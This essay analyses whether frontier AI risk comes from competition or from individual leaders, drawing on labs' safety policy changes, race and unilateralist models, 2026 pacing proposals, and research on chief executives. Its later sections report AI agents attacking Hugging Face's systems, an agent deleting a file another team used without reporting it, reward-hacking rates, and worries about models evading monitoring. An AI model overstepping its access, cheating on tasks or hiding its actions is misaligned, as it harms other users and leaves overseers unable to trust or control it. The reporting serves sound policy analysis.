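If the structural view is right, companies are likely to weaken their safety promises when competitors don't make similar ones, even under leaders who care about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their policies in ways that fit this prediction.

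OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. When the company revised the framework in April 2025, it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it could still lower its standards a long way in response to a reckless competitor.

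The revision also removed persuasion from the framework, which competition doesn't explain. According to Fortune (2025), this made testing whether models could spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that the problem needed solutions across society.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy more substantially, and Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how the exception for competitors grew. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause if it couldn't make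 its models safe enough. It also moved some stronger protections, including security against theft by hostile states, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the industry.

Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that making commitments alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. By Anthropic's own account, this had not yet happened, so the company weakened its promise in response to pressure it expected to face later.

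Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and no company could achieve the strongest security alone. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and they had doubted that it would ever pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but thinks doing so openly is better than doing so silently.

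This is fairly good evidence for the structural view, because Amodei has warned about catastrophe more than most chief executives have. But a company that wanted fewer restrictions simply to make more money could blame its rivals in the same words, which weakens the evidence.

The leaders' warnings about the race raise the same difficulty. They may sincerely believe they are trapped, but people who would rather not stop also have a reason to believe that stopping alone is useless. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Amodei and Hassabis both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn (2026),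 in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI explained how it was speeding up its research while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a slowdown.

Investors can add to the pressure. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to reporting cited in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026). Another investor defended the warnings as credible.

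### Different choices in the same race

The race model can't settle whether leaders matter, because it assumes that all the teams are alike. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out what happens when one team behaves differently, but their model can be extended to show it. Take the two teams with full enmity, µ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, whose race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. Now suppose that one team gets a leader who takes every precaution, whatever the cost, and that the other team knows this. The other team can win more easily, so it has less reason to cut corners. Its safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and it wins two races in three. The careful team never causes a disaster, so the total risk is

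(2/3) × (1 − 0.82) = 0.12

or 12 percent. The new leader doesn't have to be so strict to make a difference. If one team's enmity drops from 1 to 0.5 while the other's stays at 1, the risk falls to about 28 percent.

One leader matters much less when five teams are racing. If one team takes every precaution, the other four still have to race each other, and the risk falls only from 80 percent to about 75. The real race has at least five serious competitors, which favours the structural view, although it would be more like a two-team race if two companies pulled far ahead.

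These results don't support Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. In both examples, one team's restraint makes disaster less likely, even though that team wins less often. To conclude that restraint makes the world more dangerous, Anthropic would have to count something the model leaves out, such as the value of the safety research it could no longer do if it paused. The model may also exaggerate the temptation to cut corners. One commenter in a discussion of the model, titled *AI arms race*, suggests that a team may need some safety for its AI to work in the real world at all.

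In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices in the same race. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had "critical" hacking abilities, so it slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI had also stopped training models for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026).

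OpenAI's caution put it at a competitive disadvantage. TechSpot cites estimates that its new monitoring would need about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it watched. OpenAI could therefore run about one-sixth less AI than a competitor that had the same number of chips but skipped the monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

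Competition alone can't explain why the two companies acted differently. Their leaders' reputations can't either, because OpenAI, the company that slowed down, was the one whose leader had faced more criticism over safety. OpenAI was following a written policy after an embarrassing incident, and another chief executive might have done the same. TechSpot also raises the question of how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders influenced the decision. A two-week pause is a small sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a delay of a year.

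The incidents are better evidence for the structural view. TechSpot notes that AI agents from Anthropic and Meta had gone rogue too. Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg are very different leaders, but all three run companies that train increasingly capable agents under pressure to keep up with competitors.

Calling a risk structural can also suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, which is how the researcher Rohin Shah reads the word in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. But incentives work only when people respond to them. The Uber engineers felt pressure to make their car look good, but they still had to decide to switch off the brake. A single disaster can have both structural and personal causes, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that a category based on which causes matter most would have vague boundaries.

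Leaders can also change the incentives that others face. Anthropic has promised to delay highly capable models if every competitor with such models can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. If every company adopted a similar rule, they might all be careful because the others were, or they might all carry on while waiting for someone else to go first. A chief executive willing to go first could move the whole industry from waiting to being careful, provided that the other companies could check what the first was doing and wanted to follow.

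A few people also helped create the race by founding OpenAI and then Anthropic. In the simplest version of the model, with full enmity and µ = 1, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. Founding those companies may have affected the risk more than anything the same people can do now, because a successor at either company would inherit a race already under way.

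## The view that leaders matter because there are so few of them

One leader's choices matter more when an industry has fewer companies. Among thousands of firms, one unusually careless or careful owner makes little difference. Only about five companies are competing to build the most capable AI, and if any of them could cause a catastrophe alone, the worst decision by one of five people could affect everyone. People who hold this view can accept most of the structural argument, including that competition may explain why AI companies take risks, but they add that the same structure gives a handful of leaders far more influence than executives usually have.

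### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, studied groups in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. Even if every member wants what is best for everyone, a group whose members each act on their own judgement takes the step more often than it should, because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Schubert (2022) gives examples of such steps, including leaking information about weapons, one country trying to cool the climate by itself, and the release of rabbits in Australia.

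Suppose a step would do harm, and five leaders each estimate its value with some random error. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of that error, and the errors follow a bell curve, one leader will mistake the harm for a benefit about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake and goes ahead is

1 − 0.84⁵ = 0.58

or 58 percent, although none of them is selfish or reckless.

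In AI, the step might be to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei calls this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company," according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but a competitor with more confidence in its own tests could do it without his agreement. Founding a new company to be more careful than the others follows the same pattern, because only people who expect it to help will try.

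Bostrom and colleagues' remedy is a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position would not act. Schubert lists several ways to apply it, such as voting, talking to the others first, or deferring to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even the philosophers who proposed the principle concede that history doesn't clearly support it. Many good ideas began with someone who ignored the majority. But people could usually have abandoned those ideas if they had turned out badly, so the principle makes most sense for steps that nobody can undo.

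### Ordinary leaders and outliers

Similar arithmetic applies to any disastrous step that one leader could take alone, whether from an honest mistake or from recklessness. Suppose each of the five leaders has an independent 10 percent chance of taking such a step. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

or 41 percent. If one leader became perfectly safe, the risk from the other four would still be

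1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

so even perfection removes only seven percentage points.

Now suppose that one of the five has a 50 percent chance of taking the step. The total becomes

1 − 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.67

and an average successor would bring it back to 41 percent. Replacing this one person lowers the risk by 26 points. An ordinary leader changes little, and a reckless outlier changes a great deal.

The general formula is

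Leader's effect = (p − q) × S

where p is the chance that the leader takes the step, q is the chance that the successor does, and S is the chance that none of the other leaders does. With four others at 10 percent each, S is 0.66. With 19 others it would be 0.14, and replacing the same reckless leader would lower the risk by only about five points, because someone else would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. This is why it matters that there are so few of them.

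The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because the leaders face the same investors and rivals. At the opposite extreme, the ordinary leaders would all take the step in the same circumstances. The total risk from five of them would then be 10 percent, and making one of them safe would not reduce it, as the structural view predicts. But a leader with a 50 percent chance would raise the total to 50 percent, and replacing that person would cut it by 40 percentage points. Outliers can therefore matter even more when everyone else responds to pressure in the same way.

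It is hard to identify an outlier before a disaster. There is much better evidence about Altman's candour than about whether he is five times as likely as Hassabis or Zuckerberg to take a fatal step. Removing an ordinary leader is also risky. If one in ten possible successors were the reckless kind and the rest were ordinary, a random replacement would raise the risk by an average of 2.6 points.

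### One person or a committee

A company run by one person is more likely to make extreme decisions than a company run by a committee. In the earlier example, one leader misjudges a harmful step 16 percent of the time. If the step needed approval from a majority of five directors, each judging independently, the chance that at least three would make the same mistake is about 3 percent. If all five companies worked this way, the chance that at least one would take the step would fall from 58 percent to about 15 percent.

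Those figures hold only if the directors think for themselves. If all five follow the leader, the figure returns to 16 percent. Directors who get all their information from the chief executive will tend to share the chief executive's mistakes, so the allegation that Altman misled OpenAI's board matters here too.

Committees also block unusually good decisions. A leader with full control could cancel a profitable but dangerous project that a committee would have kept. If careful leaders balanced out reckless ones, one-person control would leave the average risk unchanged. But if the chance of disaster starts at 10 percent, a careful leader can lower it by at most 10 percentage points, while a reckless one could raise it by up to 90, so an even balance seems unlikely.

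Musk and Zuckerberg have firmer control of their companies than Altman, Amodei or Hassabis. The argument therefore predicts more unusual decisions, good or bad, at xAI and Meta, but it is not evidence that either man is reckless.

### An agreement among five people

Leaders can also agree more easily when there are few of them. Five leaders form 10 pairs, while 50 would form 1,225. If all five leaders in the example halved their chance of disaster to 5 percent, the total risk would fall from 41 to 23 percent. A leader who persuaded the others to do this would reduce the total much more than one who eliminated only their own risk. But if four of them halved their risk and the fifth took a 50 percent chance of disaster, the total would be 59 percent.

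Events in 2026 tested whether the leaders could agree. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. The main attempt to reach agreement began on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

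Amodei's first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, the agents carried out about 17,600 operations in Hugging Face's systems and forced the company to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He wrote that slowing down then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

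The plan has three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, much as bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. For example, a model that could escape ordinary containment would need certification before the company went further. The last step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments on anything from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

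Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators as well. NDTV reports that he later said pacing did not mean stopping and that the extra safety work would make progress slower and more expensive. Musk wrote "Dario is right," but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he named no policy. He had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic rents a lot of computing power from his company. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk also reshared an earlier suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models.

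### The dispute over what to limit

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, this one proposing principles for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five of them: risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside the companies, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor, and a regulator with the power to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study each model before it sped up work on the next.

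Hours later Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one that behaves as people intend, could slip out of human control if it became too far superior to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. The main requirement at the first limit would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that monitoring now relies partly on reading the reasoning that models write out, and that Brockman warned this may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

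To set the limits, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

Perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

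On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published loss figures for Claude, but he argued that loss alone would be a poor speed limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using a capability index on which higher is better:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
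| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. This second stage, reinforcement learning, can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. Kaplan warned that a limit on the first stage could push companies to rely more on the second, where badly designed rewards may teach models to pursue high scores. He preferred a combination of measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a delay before companies use a new model to help develop the next.

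OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already admitted that perplexity misses some improvements and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The two companies therefore nearly agreed on the measure's flaws. They had also published commercially sensitive data to help each other design a limit, which competitors rarely do. But they had not agreed on a number for the limit, and OpenAI had left open who would enforce it.

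### What the companies have changed

OpenAI paused its training in September. Brockman said it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. Altman said the company now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a project is safe enough, before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. He also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given the concerns about AI safety, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

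Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It says it moved more than 100 employees from capability work to safety and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It also no longer uses a new frontier model for research on more capable models in the first 14 days after training, though it exempts safety research.

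Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for the delay. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, that the company decides when its safety work is good enough, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both came out between the two essays. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. The blog accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement to investors would be a legal risk.

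Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is only 6 to 12 percent of the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

The evaluators have arrived but have less access than the companies promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi attributes this to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. Hassabis and Musk have mostly contributed ideas. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although release dates are weak evidence of how fast it is training the next ones. The limits on capability, the legal waiting period and any agreement with China were still proposals in early December. thezvi also doubts that compulsory risk reports would restrain xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google if any of them chose to game the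 reports.

### Antitrust law and verification

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint speed limit could look like a cartel. Amodei therefore wants the government to support the talks and grant an exemption. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Each position is reasonable for some measures. A company can delay its own training or admit evaluators without an agreement with its competitors. A promise by all five to stay below the same limit is legally riskier, but a law binding every company would avoid that risk.

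Each company would also need to know whether the others were keeping their promises. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem to nuclear arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance, and later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from the company's internal code.

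Evaluators inside the companies are a sensible answer, because they can examine what a satellite can't detect. They need enough access to find a violation and the freedom to report it. CzechCrunch reports that Anthropic's evaluators may publish their findings without the company interfering in the text. In *AI #189*, thezvi mentions a privately funded prize of $5 million to $20 million for better methods of helping laboratories inspect each other. None of this helps with a company or country that refuses to let inspectors in.

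### Chinese developers and open models

An agreement among the five leaders would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. A slowdown of a year or two could use up that lead, so he wants to combine a slowdown with tighter controls on chips, better protection against theft, and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether Chinese companies would push far beyond the current frontier after catching up.

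The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players race for AI. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the value of winning, the harm from losing control and their uncertainty about the prize. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the other sprints to catch up. Amodei fears the sprint, which in the model stops when the player behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when its chips are taken away. The newspaper notes that Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on incidents with Beijing.

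Neither government welcomed the September plan. Within three days President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax," and he said that whoever wins AI wins. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. So more than five people would have to agree, including at least two who lead governments.

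Models that anyone can download cause a different problem, because they increase the number of people who can act alone. If 1,000 groups had a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and each had only a 0.1 percent chance of doing so, the total risk would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63 percent. No agreement among chief executives could lower it once the model was public. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, supported independent evaluators but also said that a handful of companies must not control AI and that open models should thrive. Wider access does reduce the power of the five leaders. If the models are dangerous enough, it also makes the unilateralist's curse much worse. Leaders can hold back a dangerous capability only while their own models are ahead of the free ones.

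### The leaders' own interests

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting company leaders decide the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown can protect whichever company is ahead. A chief executive who warns that a product could endanger humanity is also advertising how powerful it is, and may seem like the one person who can be trusted with it.

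Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made the related complaint that in the second essay Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also argued that regulation for companies with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and keep others out.

Some details of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he says obeying the new rules should not protect AI companies from being sued for harm. But Anthropic already does much of what the rules would require, so complying would probably cost it less than it would cost a competitor.

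Critics who want a ban think the plan asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar replied that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, including China. If he would not, leaders can't blame the lack of such a pause entirely on their rivals, because it is partly their own choice.

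## Do leaders change what their organisations do?

If the structural view is right, a new chief executive should behave much like the old one. AI companies have rarely changed leaders, and Altman's removal in 2023 lasted only days, so the best general evidence of this comes from countries and ordinary businesses.

### National leaders who died in office

Comparing a country before and after a change of leader can mislead, because the economy also affects who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* gives two examples: coups are less likely when growth is good, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. A country that replaces its leader during a slump and then recovers might have recovered anyway.

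Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared growth in the years before and after 57 deaths since the Second World War. Growth changed significantly more around these deaths than at other times, which suggests that leaders affect growth. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank under Samora Machel. It began to grow after he died in a plane crash in 1986 and his successor moved away from central planning.

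Jones and Olken found that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed a country's growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. The effect came from autocracies, where leaders face few constraints, and there was no clear effect in democracies. This is what one would expect if constraints limit a leader's influence, but it doesn't prove that they do, because autocracies differ from democracies in other ways too.

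Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, then tried to work out which leaders had made the difference. Few had a statistically significant effect, and it was difficult to know who was good for growth and who wasn't. This is compatible with Jones and Olken's result, because a leader's record also contains a lot of luck. If τ is the typical difference between leaders, σ is the typical yearly variation from everything else, and T is the number of years in office, then

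Share of the variation in records due to leaders = τ² / (τ² + σ²/T)

If τ is 1.5 points, σ is 5 points and T is five years, the share is 31 percent. So if a country grew 4 points a year faster than expected under one leader, the best guess is that the leader added only about 1.2 of those points. Leaders can therefore matter a great deal in general even though nobody can tell from the results which ones did. The same problem affects judgements about Altman or Amodei, who have run frontier companies for only a few years.

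### Chief executives who fell ill, died or changed jobs

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used records from 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012 to measure how companies performed while their chief executives were in hospital. The same person ran the company before and after the stay, so a dip in performance could not come from a successor's new strategy. The absences affected profitability and investment. The effects were larger when the chief executive was young, and in growing companies, family-controlled companies and industries that depend on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

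AI companies are growing quickly and depend on very skilled staff, so on this evidence their leaders should matter more than most. But the Danish firms were small and medium-sized (INSEAD, 2020), and a sick boss may be harder to cover for in a firm of 30 people than at OpenAI.

The hospital study also doesn't show whether a chief executive is replaceable, because a company might do badly while nobody is in charge and then do equally well under either of two candidates. Deaths are more informative on this point because someone else takes over permanently. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) looked at how share prices moved when chief executives died in *Good and Bad CEOs*. Companies tended to gain value when old chief executives died, and many chief executives had been reducing their companies' value. The price movements also predicted later changes in operating performance, so investors seem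 to have known which companies would do better under someone else.

Another way to separate a leader's effect from the company's is to follow managers who change jobs. If a manager borrows heavily at one company and then does the same at the next, the habit probably belongs to the manager. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked about 500 top managers across large American companies and found that they had personal styles in investment, finance and organisation. The effect was modest. On average, managers' identities explained about four percentage points of the variation in company behaviour beyond what the companies' identities explained.

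In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) applied the same method to risk. They found that managers affected how strongly their companies' shares moved with the whole market, and that managers who had started their careers in a recession differed from the rest. The effects were larger in small companies and in companies without an independent board, as the researchers expected if the effects depended on a manager's influence. This study comes closest of all these to measuring a leader's appetite for risk, but share-price risk is very different from the risk of a catastrophe.

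However, boards may hire people for their styles. A board that wants to cut debt will look for someone known for doing so, and the company might have cut it under anybody. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce tested this in *Managers with and without Style* (2013) by examining chief executives who left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement. Company policies varied no more after these departures than they usually do. If AI companies are similar, a board that wanted OpenAI to grow quickly would replace Altman with someone else who wanted the same.

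### How much of a leader's record is luck

Management researchers often estimate a "CEO effect," the share of the variation in company profits that goes with the person in charge, after allowing for the year, the industry and the company. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that chance could produce much of this effect. Suppose that all chief executives are identical and that each year's profit is random. Some will still have several good years in a row and look talented. Averaging T random years leaves 1/T of the yearly variance, so

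CEO effect from luck alone ≈ 1/T

Even if all chief executives were identical, they would appear to explain about 20 percent of the variation if each served five years. Allowing first for differences between companies would reduce this to about 13 percent if each company had three chief executives. Many published estimates were not much higher, and Fitza concluded that researchers could hardly distinguish them from chance.

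Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that Fitza had overstated the role of luck. They used a multilevel model, which moves the estimate for each chief executive toward the average when there are few years of data, and found that chief executives had an effect well above chance. Fitza answered the same year that most of this effect was still luck. They disagree about the size of the effect, and neither side has shown that it is zero.

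The hospital study mostly avoids this dispute, because a chief executive's broken leg has nothing to do with luck in the market. A failing company could make its chief executive ill, but that wouldn't explain why the illnesses of other senior executives had no similar effect.

### Leaders who skipped the usual career

An average effect can hide a few extreme cases. In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda argued that a long career inside an institution filters out extreme leaders. Colleagues watch a candidate for decades and block anyone who seems too strange or risky. The people who reach the top this way are much alike, so it hardly matters which of them gets the job. Someone who gets there quickly by another route has been filtered less, and may turn out far better or far worse than a conventional candidate.

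Mukunda tested the idea on American presidents. He grouped them by how long they had held senior political office and compared the groups using historians' rankings. Presidents with little experience were more common at both the top and the bottom of the rankings. Abraham Lincoln, who had served only one two-year term in Congress, is the best-known success. There have been few presidents, and historians rank them knowing how everything turned out, which weakens the test. But the theory makes the useful prediction that unfiltered leaders vary more, even if they are no worse on average.

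Greater variation has a large effect on rare outcomes. Suppose recklessness follows a bell curve with the same average in both groups, but is twice as spread out among unfiltered leaders. The share of leaders more than three of the filtered group's standard deviations above the average is then

Filtered: 0.13 percent
Unfiltered: 6.7 percent

Dangerously reckless people and exceptionally careful people would each be about 50 times as common in the unfiltered group as in the filtered one. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much recklessness varies among chief executives.

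Founders fit the theory fairly well. Zuckerberg started Facebook as a 19-year-old student, and no employer ever promoted him to the top. Musk has run his own companies since his twenties. Altman came to OpenAI from investing in start-ups, not from a career in AI research. Amodei rose through research jobs at Google and OpenAI, but became a chief executive by leaving to start a company. Hassabis has passed through more of a filter than the other four. He co-founded DeepMind, then spent years inside Google before it put him in charge of its combined AI laboratories in 2023.

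Investors and customers filter founders too, since a founder who can't raise money can't build frontier AI. This probably favours confidence and speed over caution. The public has also watched most of these men for a decade or more, so they are less likely than an unknown outsider to be a complete surprise. Still, a successor promoted from within would probably be more conventional than the founder, which would reduce the risk if the founder was unusually reckless and increase it if the founder was unusually careful.

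*Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, gives another reason to expect large differences. Managers have limited attention and tend to spend it on what they know best. In a complex environment, this can make companies behave very differently even when their managers differ only slightly in expertise. One leader might keep asking about security and another about products, because those are the subjects they understand. This is a theory, not a measurement, but a frontier AI company is certainly a complex environment.

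### Safety grades for AI companies

The most detailed comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table compares the July scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025):

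| Company | Leader | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Altman | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Musk | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI in July, so companies under similar competitive pressure don't all behave alike. But xAI's score fell by almost half in seven months and Meta's rose by a fifth while Musk and Zuckerberg stayed in charge, so new leaders can't explain either change. Part of the explanation may be that the index added two indicators on current harms. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so the experts had less information about it.

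The five companies' grades differed least in existential safety, the category closest to the question of catastrophe, and all of them were poor. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI an F. In governance and accountability, the grades ranged from a B to an F. The scale stops at F, so it may hide some differences among the lowest-scoring companies.

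Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, as Anthropic and OpenAI had. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this happened before governments had put a durable alternative in place. A similar retreat under four very different leaders strengthens the structural view. But the first company's retreat may have made it easier for the others to follow, in which case its leader had more influence than the rest.

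### How often the models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, tests the models themselves instead of grading policies. One test measures reward hacking, when an AI agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan put models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times:

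| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

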